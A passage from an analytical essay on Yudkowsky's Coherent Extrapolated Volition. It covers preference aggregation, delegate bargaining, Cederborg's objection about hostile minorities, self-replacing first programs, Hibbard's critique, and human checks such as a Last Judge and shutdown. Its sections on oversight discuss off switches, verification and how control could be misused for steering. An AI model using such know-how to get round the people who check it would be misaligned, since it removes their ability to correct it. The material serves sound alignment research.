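- A Last Judge checks that the answer makes sense.

His sample program varied only how far to extrapolate people and which of two orders to use.

If the programmers gave up on CEV as first defined, they might extrapolate a single idealized human instead, or an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. Yudkowsky would allow them only about three tries, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58. Sixteen tries would give them 4 bits. He called it gerrymandering to search through several workable solutions for one that suited them especially well.

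Arbital also warns that if a definition passes only after a dozen attempts, it is probably the first one whose remaining flaws are all hidden. If each bad definition has a 5% chance of passing the final check, the chance that at least one gets through is 14% after three bad definitions and 46% after twelve.

### Circular preferences

Some people have inconsistent wishes. In an example from Arbital, a pizza eater prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Experiments in behavioral economics have found circular preferences like these, which can arise because each comparison draws attention to a different quality. Onions may seem savory next to pineapple, pineapple juicy next to mushrooms, and mushrooms better for the breath next to onions. If a waiter charged a cent for each swap to a preferred slice, this person could pay three cents and end up with the slice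 they started with.

Arbital suggests ways to help a person whose preferences among three pizza toppings form a circle, but these may give different answers. The person might pick pineapple if they saw all three slices at once, enjoy mushrooms most, and ask for onions once someone had explained the circle. Arbital considers it unhelpful to refuse to deal with the person, or to give them green peppers because the helper likes green peppers. Even a person with muddled preferences has some firm wishes, such as not to be poisoned.

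A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members do. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives an example that can be restated with pizza toppings. One third of the voters rank the toppings onions, pineapple, mushrooms; another third rank them pineapple, mushrooms, onions; and the rest rank them mushrooms, onions, pineapple. Two thirds then prefer onions to pineapple, two thirds prefer pineapple to mushrooms, and two thirds prefer mushrooms to onions. An AI that settled each pair by majority vote would have no stable answer, and giving people more knowledge wouldn't necessarily remove the circularity.

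A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives one way to avoid circles. If each person's preferences and the group's follow the usual rules of expected utility, and the group goes along with unanimous preferences, then the group must be maximizing a weighted sum of its members' utilities. A commenter discussing *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) thought this result more relevant to CEV than Arrow's theorem about voting. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and the AI can't set them without a common scale for how strongly people feel.

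### A parliament of delegates

In *Moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) had suggested a way to take strong feelings into account without such a scale. He was writing about one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. The person imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be right. The delegates bargain, trade favors and then vote. If someone gives utilitarianism a 10% chance and egoism 90%, the egoist delegates will get their way most of the time. But the utilitarians can give up their influence on other issues in return for what they care about most, so the person might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on preventing human extinction.

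With ordinary majority voting, the egoists would have no reason to bargain, because they could win every vote. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning, so the majority makes concessions to reduce its risk of losing. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins.

Newberry and Ord illustrate this with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She gives 40% of her belief to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to a view on which pigs matter but clams don't, 10% to a view on which all animals matter, and 20% to an absolute ban on eating pork. Pork pie is the favorite of the largest group, but the delegates from the other three views strongly oppose it. The 10% who care about all animals also oppose the clams. The curry is few delegates' first choice, but none of them strongly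 object to it, and Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly settle on it.

Yudkowsky adapted this idea for CEV by replacing the theories with people. On Arbital, he used it to explain why vegans shouldn't need to seize control of the program to protect animals. Suppose vegans are 5% of the population. If nobody bargains with them, they will vote for their ideal world, and everyone else will believe it has a 1 in 20 chance of winning. Most people would gain little from hurting animals, so they can agree to stop in return for the vegans' votes on everything else. Because a minority can expect to get what it cares about most, it has one less motive to fight over the starting program.

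Bargaining can also be better than compromise. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a pleasant, conventional utopia, and a small group wants as much total well-being as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the small group takes every other galaxy within reach, both get nearly everything they want. Such a deal is harder when people care about the same thing in different ways. For example, two people who each want the whole universe to worship their own god have little to trade. In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) sees a further benefit in giving everyone's moral views a seat in a real parliament, because one wrong theory is then less likely to control everything.

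### Cederborg's objection

Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) describes a serious flaw in the parliament. Because the delegates believe that chance will settle the vote, failing to reach a deal is like letting a randomly chosen person become dictator. That gives enormous bargaining power to anyone who sincerely wants to hurt other people.

Suppose 99% of people would use a superintelligence to make a good world, which each of them values at +1. The other 1% would use it to make a hell for everyone but themselves, which the 99% value at −100. If the delegates fail to agree, the 99% expect

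0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

A future in which the 99% get nothing is worth 0 to them, so they would prefer it to the vote. The 1% can therefore demand control over how the AI uses all the world's resources in exchange for not creating hell, and the 99% will agree.

The size of the hostile group matters less than how much harm it wants to do. If a share p of people would cause a harm of size h, the others' expected value is (1 − p) − ph, which is negative whenever h is greater than (1 − p)/p. That threshold is 99 if 1% of people are hostile and 999,999 if one person in a million is, and a superintelligence could probably devise harm that great.

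If the harms were greater, the majority would have to accept an outcome worse than nothing. If the 99% value hell at −10,000, the vote is worth 0.99 − 100 = −99.01 to them, so they would accept a guaranteed outcome worth −99. Cederborg describes fanatics who believe that all heretics deserve the worst possible punishment, but who would give up a small chance of inflicting it for near certainty of a lesser one. The heretics' delegates vote for the lesser punishment because it is the best deal they can get. A commenter noted that the same thing could happen among five people with some cake if one of them enjoys spanking the others.

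A ban on threats wouldn't solve this, because Cederborg's fanatics aren't bluffing. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a forum post about bargaining, distinguishes players who choose a harmful fallback only because the other side will give in from players who, like the fanatics, would choose it anyway.

Bostrom's original parliament has the same flaw in principle, but it would rarely matter there. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* points out that it would be surprising if one of the moral theories a person takes seriously called for hurting the others. But among billions of people, some will certainly want to hurt others. Cederborg has also observed that nobody noticed the problem for over a decade.

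In a 2023 Arbital note, Yudkowsky agreed that this objection was more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the starting point for negotiations. He also wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

### What should happen without a deal?

The objection applies directly to the 2016 version of CEV if it uses Bostrom's random vote. It doesn't apply in the same way to the 2004 essay's rules, which have no parliament. Under those rules, the AI acts on a wish only if many people strongly agree on it and strong disagreement doesn't counter it. A wish to create hell would meet very strong opposition, and if people can't agree, the AI leaves things alone. But Yudkowsky soon moved those rules out of the core of the first program, so this protection may be missing.

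The parliament could use a different fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explain that this choice matters a lot because no side will accept a deal that is worse for it than the fallback, and a side that gains little from a deal can hold out for better terms. Besides a random dictator, they consider an imaginary outcome in which every side gets the worst available result by its own standards, and an outside default such as doing nothing.

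Their method, the Nash bargaining solution, can be applied to the 99% and the 1%. It raises each side's gain over the fallback to the power of that side's share of the votes, multiplies the two results, and picks the option with the largest product. Suppose the two sides can agree on any chance q of hell, with a good world otherwise. The expected value for the 99% is then 1 − 101q. If the 1% value hell at 1 and everything else at 0, their expected value is q.

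- **Everyone's worst result.** This is −100 for the 99% and 0 for the 1%. The product is (101 − 101q)^0.99 × q^0.01, which is largest at q = 0.01. The 99% again expect −0.01, just as they did with a random dictator. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the two always coincide when two sides rank two options in opposite orders.
- **Doing nothing.** This is 0 for both sides. The product is (1 − 101q)^0.99 × q^0.01, which is largest when q is about 0.0001. The 99% now expect 0.99, so the hostile group costs them only 1% of what they could have had.

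Doing nothing is therefore a much better fallback here. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of hell is still a terrible thing to concede, though, and the majority would presumably offer something else instead. The disadvantage of this fallback is that it strengthens people who are happy with the world as it is, because they can wait for a better offer. And if all eight billion people have to gain, somebody will probably prefer doing nothing to every proposal.

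*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* examines several other ways for an AI to combine wishes and finds a problem with each:

| How the AI combines wishes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Delegates bargain as if chance will settle the vote | A small group that wants to do terrible harm can dictate the terms |
| Delegates know that the most votes will win | A united 51% can do anything to the other 49%, even for a mild preference |
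| The AI adds up everyone's scores after giving them equal variance | One person with a single favorite outcome can outvote billions |
| Delegates may vote only for actions that make nobody worse off | No action qualifies, because anything the AI does, including nothing, will make things worse for someone |

Cederborg thinks the designs that can produce an answer all fail because they let other people's preferences about a person, whom he calls Steve, shape the AI's goals concerning him, without giving him meaningful control over this. He concludes that Steve should oppose any AI that does what a group wants, which includes every version of CEV. The 2004 rules weaken this conclusion somewhat, because strong opposition can block a mild wish. But Steve's objection is only one among eight billion, so his safety depends on whether other people object to hurting him.

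*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* proposes fixing this by having the AI ignore any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person approves of the AI taking it into account. The fanatics then can't vote to torture heretics, so the heretics have no reason to make concessions to them to prevent it.

The rule would stop the fanatics, but it is close to the kind of right that Yudkowsky refused to write into the starting program. Someone would also have to define "well-being" before running it, because a fanatic who sincerely believes that suffering purifies the soul would say he wants to punish Steve for Steve's own good.

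## The first program and its replacement

Yudkowsky could leave moral rules out of the starting program partly because he didn't expect that program to last. CEV is an initial dynamic, a first procedure for finding out what people would want in its place. He wrote that the programmers should try their best to make it perfect, but that it didn't have to be exactly right the first time.

### Asking for a replacement

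The last clause of the definition, "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", stands for the procedure's ability to rewrite or replace itself, which Yudkowsky called renormalization. It would go roughly like this:

1. The programmers write a satisfactory way of extrapolating people's volitions. They may spend years adjusting it.
2. The program improves itself in obvious ways, for example by finding a faster method of modeling people.
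3. It works out what people would want to run in its place.
4. It installs the answer. If the answer is another procedure of the same kind, people's volitions can replace that one too.

Yudkowsky worded the question in the third step in three ways, each broader than the last: what procedure for extrapolating volitions people would want, what the code of a Friendly AI should look like, and what code humanity wants to run. The wording limits which answers are possible. Suppose people would want a written constitution, a few machines to watch for asteroids, and no superintelligence. An AI searching only for a better way to extrapolate volitions could never reach that answer. Yudkowsky wanted to allow it, and his list of possible replacements includes a legislative procedure, a constitution and a god.

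An AI with a fixed goal of satisfying people's extrapolated volitions couldn't accept such replacements. The volitions could change what the AI does for people but not the part of it that consults them. The AI in Yudkowsky's June 2004 message avoids this problem because its own decisions approximate humankind's, so a decision to scrap its code would come from the same source as its other decisions. He admitted that he wasn't sure how to define this formally.

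### A Nice Place to Live

Yudkowsky distinguished CEV as a first program from CEV as a Nice Place to Live, meaning a lasting order of the world. He thought it would do reasonably well as a lasting order if someone added a few extra rules, which he called auxiliary dynamics. He gave three examples:

- The AI should choose a small set of background rules for everyone, and not optimize every detail of people's lives.
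- People should be able to understand the rules, so that they can predict and manipulate their world.
- There should be few enough rules for a person to learn them all in a reasonable time.

Yudkowsky used "background rule" to mean something that people would experience as a fact of nature and not as a law. One of the current rules is that people grow old, lose neurons and die. A better one might be that injuries heal overnight. People could plan their lives around a few dozen such rules, and Yudkowsky thought this world would be easier to understand than any modern legal system.

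He still wanted to leave these rules out of the first program. They are complicated, so they make the program harder to write, and they are guesses, so they may be wrong. They matter only if people want to live under their own extrapolated volition, and people might prefer to live under something else. A decent first program should also be able to work the rules out for itself. And once they are part of the structure, they are harder to take out than they would have been to add later. For example, if the program could install only what people today can understand, it couldn't install a better arrangement that takes a century to understand. (His last reason was that such rules are too much fun to speculate about.)

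The two purposes need different designs. It would be maddening to live for a thousand years under an AI that changed the weather for reasons nobody could follow, but a program that answers one question and then disappears doesn't need to be pleasant to live under.

These arguments work best if the first program is competent and people replace it quickly. If it has misdefined what people want, limiting it to a few understandable rules might contain the damage and help people notice the mistake. The argument that a good program could work out this limit for itself doesn't apply to a bad one.

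### The two-day revision

Yudkowsky hadn't drawn this distinction when he first wrote the essay. Two days later he realized he had been designing a first program and a place to live at the same time. He left the original text as it was and added a passage about what needed to change.

The main change concerned the rules on coherence and influence, which make the AI slow to say "yes" and quick to listen to "no". Those rules are sensible for a government that people have to live under, but they also apply to any proposal to change them. Suppose the programmers require 90% agreement for every change, and 80% of people would prefer a threshold of 60%. That proposal fails because it also needs 90%, so the programmers' guess stays in force as long as more than a tenth of humanity supports it.

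Yudkowsky said such a system had too much inertia. He wanted a strong enough win to be able to rewrite the first program entirely, where the old rules would have produced something like a political compromise. He thought he would like to live in a world that required compromise about ordinary rules but not about the rules for making rules. If people have to compromise on whether to keep compromising, they will probably settle on a weaker form of compromise and then have to use it to settle the next dispute.

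The old rules would also have made it almost impossible to ask for a replacement. Anything Fred the hunter-gatherer might eventually say about a Friendly AI's code is far from his present self. It is also a "do this". In the illustrative numbers from the cheesecake case, a "do this" loses half its force at each step and needs a force of 0.6 to succeed, so even a unanimous wish would fall to 0.5 after one step and fail.

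Yudkowsky therefore reclassified the rules on coherence and influence as auxiliary dynamics. They might still appear in the first program, but only if they didn't slow change, require unrealistic unanimity to reach better rules, or otherwise hinder writing a coherent replacement.

The change removes some protection as well as inertia. Yudkowsky considered a case in which humanity formed two coherent blocks, one of 80% and one of 20%, and the larger voted to take away the smaller's say. Under the original rules, strong opposition from a fifth of humanity might well have stopped them. If a strong win can rewrite everything, 80% might be enough to do it. He called this a real possibility but wouldn't add a rule against it, just as he wouldn't write in a bill of rights.

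### What is left in the first program

The revised program still needs models of people, the improvements to apply to those models, and a way to find out which of their desires people want it to count. It also has to combine the results into one answer and, presumably, still stop when people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate.

The revised version still isn't well-defined as engineering, which Yudkowsky required of it. He never said how strong a win must be to count as "sufficiently strong". In the definition of CEV, coherence is explicitly not a majority vote, but elsewhere in the essay a majority of extrapolated volitions decides whether chimpanzees become citizens and what "wisdom" means. A programmer would have to choose between these readings, and the choice could determine whether the 20% still have a say.

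It is also unclear what it means for people to agree on a program. If billions of extrapolated people each wrote one, probably no two would match, so the AI would have to look for agreement on particular features and assemble a program from them. Suppose the replacement depends on 20 choices, and 90% of people favor the winning option on each. If people's opinions on the choices are unrelated, only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, would get exactly the program they wanted. That may be fine, since most people would get nearly everything they asked for. But features that are popular separately may work badly together, so the AI should also extrapolate people's reactions to the whole program.

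Some moral questions arise before the program can predict what people would want. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be a person, and running it could then be wrong. To avoid this, the programmers need a definition of a sentient simulation. Yudkowsky worried that restricting the AI to models without sentience might bias its predictions or stop it from getting started. The restriction might even prevent the AI from predicting what people would decide about which simulations are sentient. He had no answer and wrote, "Ask me again about this problem in a year."

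People also do not get to vote on the first program. In *Update to Friendly AI theory*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote, presumably as a joke, that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the whole species was okay with his plan.

### Why the first program is collective

Several people asked Yudkowsky why he didn't give each individual their own wish, which would avoid the danger of a tyrannical majority. He replied that this might be a good final arrangement but couldn't be the first one. People who decide together can vote to let everyone go their own way. He called starting with a separate share of power for each person "a one-way hatch", because no one would then have the authority to change how the shares work.

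Suppose the programmers give everyone a private domain and a rule that nobody may interfere in anyone else's, but forget to cover people whom the owners create. One owner creates people in order to torture them. Everybody else wants to change the rule, but the rule lets him block the change. The others could agree to follow majority decisions, but their agreement wouldn't bind him. With a collective first program, they could correct the programmers' mistake.

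An individual program also needs a definition of an individual from the start, so it would settle the hard cases before anyone had considered them. Yudkowsky asked about infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease. If the AI followed only their own extrapolated volitions, some of them might not want what others would consider a rescue. Infants might become the super-infants he feared, and their parents' wishes would count only if the infants' own volitions included them. But he didn't think it was obvious how infants should be treated. People in the thirty-second century might be used to far stranger minds and let the infants go their own way, or they might require a six-year-old to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to become next.

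He imagined people later calling him a bastard for putting infants' free will at risk in this way. In that case, he wrote, the majority would correct him "with no harm done". That is true only if they correct him before the AI acts on the infants.

Christian Rovner, who had pressed Yudkowsky about inalienable rights, raised the libertarian version of the objection. Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner wanted a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. Rovner answered that he wanted minorities to have power only over themselves. Yudkowsky pointed out that this was an individual program again, and Rovner concluded that he himself must be a pure libertarian. He said he wasn't imposing his view on anyone, since libertarianism means not imposing your will on others. Yudkowsky told him to take it one step further and say, "I won't impose my libertarianism on humankind."

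Yudkowsky conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to build a program that allows coercion, even given the one-way argument. He had once been a libertarian who would have ruled out the slightest touch without consent, but he was no longer sure, partly because people affect each other without permission in so much of human life. If the one-way argument had run in the other direction, he would have advocated starting with individuals. Rovner said he thought he understood but still felt uncomfortable.

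Rovner had reason to object, because the one-way argument shows only that people could move from a collective arrangement to an individual one. A majority that enjoys its power might never vote to give it up. Coercion can also be irreversible. If a majority has Rovner's mind altered so that he stops objecting, a later vote for liberty comes too late for him. The case for a collective start is therefore strongest if the first program does very little before people replace it.

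A mixed arrangement might help, such as Cederborg's proposal in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, which keeps a collective decision but gives each person some control over which preferences about them count. This protection would be weak if the majority could vote it away, but by making it permanent the programmers would take the kind of one-way step that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid. They could choose something in between, such as a rule that applies to the choice of the first replacement but doesn't bind the replacement itself.

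### Where the rewriting might end

Yudkowsky wrote that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". People's wishes can improve the definition of volition only if the AI already has a definition good enough to find out what those wishes are. The programmers have to supply this first definition, and their choice may affect where the rewriting ends. Two acceptable definitions might lead to different stable outcomes, such as a world government and a million independent cities.

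He suggested that the AI could survey the possible starting points and the final systems they lead to, and predict what humane philosophers would think of them all. If one stood out as best, the AI could choose it. If several were good, his response was "okay. Whatever", as long as people ended up somewhere nice. But the AI would have to use its first definition of volition to predict the philosophers' opinions, so the survey would depend at least partly on that starting point.

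Ben Goertzel described a related difficulty in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, his 2005 message to SL4. Suppose that minds tend to settle into one of a few stable outlooks as they gain knowledge, and that each person could reach several of them depending on their surroundings. An AI could choose the outlook that most people reach in most surroundings, but Goertzel wasn't at all comfortable with that. It could also divide the universe among the outlooks in proportion to how often people reach them, but perhaps nobody with any of these outlooks would favor such a division.

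Goertzel proposed involving living people at every stage. A machine would extrapolate humanity's volition, and people would study the result together. A second machine would then extrapolate the volition of people who had studied the first result, and so on. Once successive results substantially agreed for a few rounds, people could begin to trust them. He liked that humans would take part in deciding their own fate, though he presented the idea mainly for amusement. However, agreement between rounds could mean that the first result was right or that people adopted its conclusions because they had read them.

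CEV has a similar problem even if nobody reads the forecast, because the AI predicts what people will want in a future it helps to shape. Suppose the AI can install order A or order B. If people who grow up under A prefer A and people who grow up under B prefer B, either choice would give people what they want. If people under each order come to prefer the other, neither choice would give them what they want. The AI could avoid this circularity by extrapolating people in an imagined world where it does nothing, but those people might destroy themselves or damage their own minds.

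### Hibbard's critique

Bill Hibbard published his *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* in December 2005. He thought the theory improved on the institute's earlier guidelines but doubted that the extrapolation would converge. The AI can predict only a probability distribution over possible futures, and there may be no single collective volition that fits the whole range.

Hibbard also asked what would happen after a failed extrapolation. In the essay, it ends in a safe shutdown, but that doesn't stop anyone else from building a superintelligence by other methods. Hibbard thought the institute was unlikely to finish first against Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense, and that the government would take over the project if it did. He cited as a precedent George Davida, a computer scientist who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and, according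 to Hibbard, was threatened with prison if he continued or publicized the work. Hibbard concluded that a theory which will probably fail to converge, and whose supporters stay out of politics, would have no real effect. Yudkowsky claimed that humanity would be no worse off if the programmers switched the AI off before the final step, but even if that is true, everyone would still be in the same race with less time left.

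Hibbard also complains that a young AI needs values to guide its learning before it can extrapolate anyone, and that the essay doesn't supply any. Arbital's plan partly answers this, because it builds CEV on top of a system that learns goals, by telling an AI that already understands instructions to carry out CEV. But this arrangement lasts only "until the first time the CEV agent rewrites itself". After that, people depend on code that the AI wrote, so a misunderstanding in the original system could shape every later version.

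Hibbard also objected that the essay assumes a "final" state of human history, whereas there has always been room for further progress. He preferred continuing interaction between a superintelligence and humanity to computing a collective volition in advance. The objection seems partly mistaken. Yudkowsky did write about final dynamics and endpoints, but an endpoint in this sense is a procedure that people no longer want to replace. People could still change everything else. He also wrote that he didn't expect humankind to use CEV forever.

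But Yudkowsky allowed that the bill of rights he expected in the replacement might permanently bind every later system. Humanity's first vote could then limit later votes, even if people had changed their minds.

Recent writing on alignment has returned to Hibbard's concern. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a specification of values becomes dangerous for highly autonomous systems once it stops updating from the process it governs. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint, and aims at an evolving mixture of goals that many different people pursue. A replaceable first program avoids part of this problem because its content isn't fixed. But it updates from predictions about people, and if those predictions are wrong, real people's objections might not correct them.

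### Emergency first aid

Yudkowsky guessed that people would want only "emergency first aid" from CEV and would prefer to do the rest of humanity's work themselves. Samantha Atkins objected that even this would be a gift from outside humanity, and asked why people shouldn't improve themselves instead. Yudkowsky replied that humans would have built and paid for the AI to fix things, so in a highly abstract sense humanity would be solving its own problems. The best plan he could think of was for people to live under CEV for a while, so that they had time to grow up.

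That plan makes the timing of the replacement important. If the AI asks for one immediately, it has to rely on rough models of people who have had no time to grow up. Yudkowsky thought a rough extrapolation might be enough to write a successor, but it is much easier to agree on stopping an epidemic than on a constitution. If the AI waits, people may live for decades under a program without the rules meant to make it livable. A modest first replacement could help with both problems. The AI could install a version of CEV with a few understandable background rules, act only in emergencies, and leave the larger question until people could vote on it themselves.

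## Checking the outcome before it is final

Before the AI replaces itself, even with something modest, someone could check what it predicts will happen. Yudkowsky considered this because any first program, not only CEV, might work as designed and still harm people. The programmers might define volition exactly as they intended, and the AI might apply that definition correctly, but the definition could still be bad. Testing the code for errors wouldn't reveal this, so someone would have to compare the predicted outcome with what people had hoped for.

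The programmers could choose someone for their tolerance and broad-mindedness to check the outcome as a Last Judge. The judge answers only 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop, and can't give reasons, ask for changes or approve only part of the outcome.

### Should the past have a veto?

Yudkowsky argued against a judge by imagining how Americans of 1800 would react to America in 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone, while other people might be horrified that federal law forced every state to treat Black people as people. Most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. He thought something about the future was certain to horrify present-day people too, precisely because things would get better. He suggested that people might abandon private property, or that someone might move everyone's mind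 onto a computer whether they liked it or not.

The judge therefore has to tell shocking improvements from shocking disasters. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 predicted outcomes would be disasters, and a judge rejects 90 of them but also rejects 450 of the 900 good outcomes because they are shocking. Disasters then make up about 2% of the outcomes the judge accepts, down from 10% without a check, but five out of six rejections are mistakes. A more tolerant judge might reject only 90 of the good outcomes but also only 60 of the disasters. Fewer of this judge's rejections are mistakes, but nearly 5% of the accepted outcomes are disasters.

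The stricter judge is better if a mistaken "no" causes a delay of only a few years, but it could be catastrophic if a careless rival is about to launch its own AI.

Yudkowsky didn't think he would be a reliable judge. He imagined a future in which extrapolated humanity lets infants develop into something other than human adults. The judge would see the weeping parents, read the wise philosophical justifications and have to decide whether to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky didn't expect this future, but said that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten right.

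Yudkowsky's general safety rule was to trust nothing until you see it work better than you do. Before the programmers set the AI irrevocably in motion, it would have to be significantly better than they are at checking whether a Friendly AI works sensibly. They could test this by hiding known flaws in trial versions and comparing how many they and the AI found. This test would cover only the kinds of flaws they could think of, and trustworthy parts may still fail when combined. He expected a finished theory to specify how much verification is enough.

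### Stopping without steering

Yudkowsky thought programmers should not adjust a running CEV, because they would be taking over the world. But they had no obligation to run it. At any time before the AI was irrevocably in motion, they could shut it down, or leave that decision to a team vote or a Last Judge.

People make a similar distinction in ordinary morality. A surgeon may refuse to perform an operation, but may not perform a different one without the patient's consent. Likewise, a programmer who can steer the AI can choose among all the futures it could bring about, while one who can only stop it leaves people with the world they already had.

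Someone who controls the AI's off switch can use threats to steer the outcome. Suppose a programmer announces that he will shut down the AI unless the future includes a monarchy with himself as king. People who badly need the AI's help might agree. The rule therefore works only if the AI ignores such threats, including when it predicts what people want.

Hibbard's preference for continuing interaction between humanity and a superintelligence suggests another kind of check, in which people could approve many small changes, living with each before deciding on the next. An American of 1990 would find the America of 2000 much less shocking than an American of 1800 would. But if the AI revises its plan after every refusal, the people living through the early steps will have influenced the plan. That may be acceptable if everyone takes part in the decisions, but not if only the programmers do.

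### Counting the attempts

Programmers who stop one version of CEV may want to try another. Yudkowsky's limit of three tries gives them about 1.6 bits of influence, while sixteen tries would give them 4 bits, enough to make four choices between two equally likely options.

These figures are upper limits that apply only if the programmers see every result and pick their favorite. They have less influence if they honestly accept the first result that is good enough. But if they secretly want their own religion to win, and each definition they try has a 1 in 16 chance of producing that outcome, they will get it about 18% of the time within three attempts and about 64% within sixteen. Yudkowsky would have sternly warned his imaginary al-Qaeda programmers against checking that humanity ended up following Islam.

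The number of bits needed to choose between futures doesn't measure how different those futures are. Thomas Cederborg's *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (2023) gives an example based on his objection to bargaining among delegates. A group of fanatics has one holy law that forbids negotiating with heretics and another that requires them to do whatever it takes to raise their children in the right religion. If the extrapolation makes them willing to negotiate, they end up in charge of the universe, and if it doesn't, a smaller group with a different religion does. Because one small detail of the procedure decides which group rules, a programmer who could set that detail would need only 1 bit to choose between them.

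Repeated attempts also make a judge's "no" less neutral. A judge whose single refusal ends the project can't push humanity toward any particular future, but if the programmers keep changing the definition until a judge says "yes", the outcome will be one that suits the judge. A fixed limit on attempts prevents much of this influence.

Yudkowsky thought a first failure meant that the programmers had demanded too little of themselves and should rethink their whole strategy before trying again. He wrote that a team that needed more than three attempts was incompetent, even if it saved the human species. But he also thought it might be better to go on despite accusations of gerrymandering than to let humanity perish. That exception is hard to limit, because any team that fears a rival can claim that humanity will perish unless it tries again.

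### If most people stay selfish

A judge would be most useful if extrapolation worked correctly but people's wishes turned out to be terrible. In 2004, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if only 20% of people were nice or would become nice when extrapolated. He thought 20% might be enough to account for all the kindness that people remember and pass on.

The other 80% are selfish, so they wouldn't vote to send themselves to hell. But they might pass a rule that anyone with computing power can do anything with it, including creating innocent people and torturing them. This wouldn't harm the voters, and the victims couldn't vote against it because they wouldn't exist yet. Besides taking away the other 20%'s say, the majority might vote to make sure that they grew up selfish too.

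Arbital's 2016 version describes a harsher case, in which 90% of extrapolated humanity approves of owning artificial people as slaves, as long as the voters themselves are among the owners. Any reasonable method of extrapolation gives the same result, so the programmers can't fix it by finding a mistake. The majority also wants slavery strongly enough to outweigh the minority in a parliament of delegates.

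A majority might not have to want something very strongly to outweigh a minority that objects. Under the illustrative scoring rule for coherence, a 10% minority that objects with full strength and no muddle has a weight of 10. An unmuddled 90% majority outweighs it if the strength of the majority's wish is above 10/90, or about 0.11. If the AI doubles the weight of objections, this threshold rises to about 0.22. For an 80% majority, the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.5.

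Yudkowsky doubted that most people lacked the wish to be better, because it seemed to him to exist in every culture. But he called this intuition "worthless reasoning" and pointed out that history books seldom include interviews with people of below-average character.

### Testing the refusal to write in rights

Yudkowsky refused to address this problem by adding a right against slavery or torture, even though he guessed that people would later say their inalienable rights should never have been up for a vote. He argued that a programmer who adjusts CEV until the result looks right might as well abandon it. An unadjusted extrapolation might show that humankind is kinder than anyone expected, and he thought the programmers would then be terribly ashamed of having interfered. He told Christian Rovner that it takes courage to refuse to take over the world when doing so seems like a good idea.

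He also expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. If each right independently had a 70% chance of being correct, a list of ten would be entirely correct only 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3% of the time. But he could have written only the right he was surest of, perhaps that nobody may create people in order to torture them. He might reasonably have been 99% sure of that one, which makes the argument from error much weaker.

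Yudkowsky's argument about fairness still applies to writing in a single right. The al-Qaeda programmers may be 99% sure of some religious law, and a policy of writing in whatever you are sure of would let them include it. Writing in a right is also technically difficult, because the AI would need definitions of "person" and "torture", and Yudkowsky didn't know how to define a sentient simulation.

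But an off switch also lets the programmers' moral views affect the outcome. They could refuse to launch an AI that would permit torture, just as they could rule out that future in advance by building in a right against torture. With the right in place, the AI goes on to look for a future that respects it, so the programmers have helped choose that future. If they use the off switch instead, the AI doesn't bring about any future.

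If the majority is selfish, one well-chosen right might have produced a decent world, while Yudkowsky's 2004 design, which includes no such right, can lead only to a terrible world or a shutdown. Making the right a default that later programs could remove would not help, because a majority that wanted slaves would remove it.

### The three-stage check

Arbital's 2016 version proposes something between a bill of rights and an off switch. The argument for it begins with why the contributors, the people who fund, build or otherwise make the AI possible, should give up control. The usual reason is fairness to everyone else, but in the 90% case giving up control would be unfair to the artificial people. The selfish majority never supported or permitted the project, so the contributors wouldn't betray its supporters by keeping control. The contributors also can't defer to humanity as the better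 judge, because they would still disapprove of its choice after their own extrapolation.

The AI would proceed in this order:

1. **Extrapolate everyone.** The AI works out the CEV of everyone on Earth as though nobody were going to check it.
2. **Ask the contributors.** It extrapolates the contributors and lets them vote on the result. They can only accept or reject it. If they accept, the AI runs it.
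3. **Try a fallback.** If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out the parts of people that, given unchecked power, would act alone and without concern for others. The contributors vote on this result too.
4. **Fail safely.** If they reject the fallback, the AI shuts down, and people either rethink the project or follow a plan they agreed on earlier.

The AI also has to delete any concern about the contributors' vote from its model of the public. Otherwise, the extrapolated public might offer the contributors something in return for a "yes", perhaps a galaxy each, and the contributors would then be using their veto to steer the outcome. The AI has to stop the extrapolated contributors from considering whether they would prefer the fallback, too. They decide only whether the result is too horrible to allow, so they can't turn down a decent outcome in the hope of a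 better one.

Arbital describes the fallback as poetic justice. Suppose Alice would ignore everyone else if she had power, but demands that the AI count the part of her that would do so. If acting alone is acceptable, the contributors may act alone in leaving that part out. If it isn't, Alice can't fairly object to losing the part of her that would act alone.

But the fallback might keep the slave owners. Suppose a man would treat every living human considerately even with unlimited power, but sees nothing wrong with hurting artificial people. He passes the test unless "others" includes artificial people. The programmers would have to decide that in advance, which is close to writing in the right that Yudkowsky had refused to include. A tyrant who sincerely wanted to save everyone's soul by force might also pass, since he would be acting with concern for others. The contributors could still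 reject the result, but then the AI would shut down.

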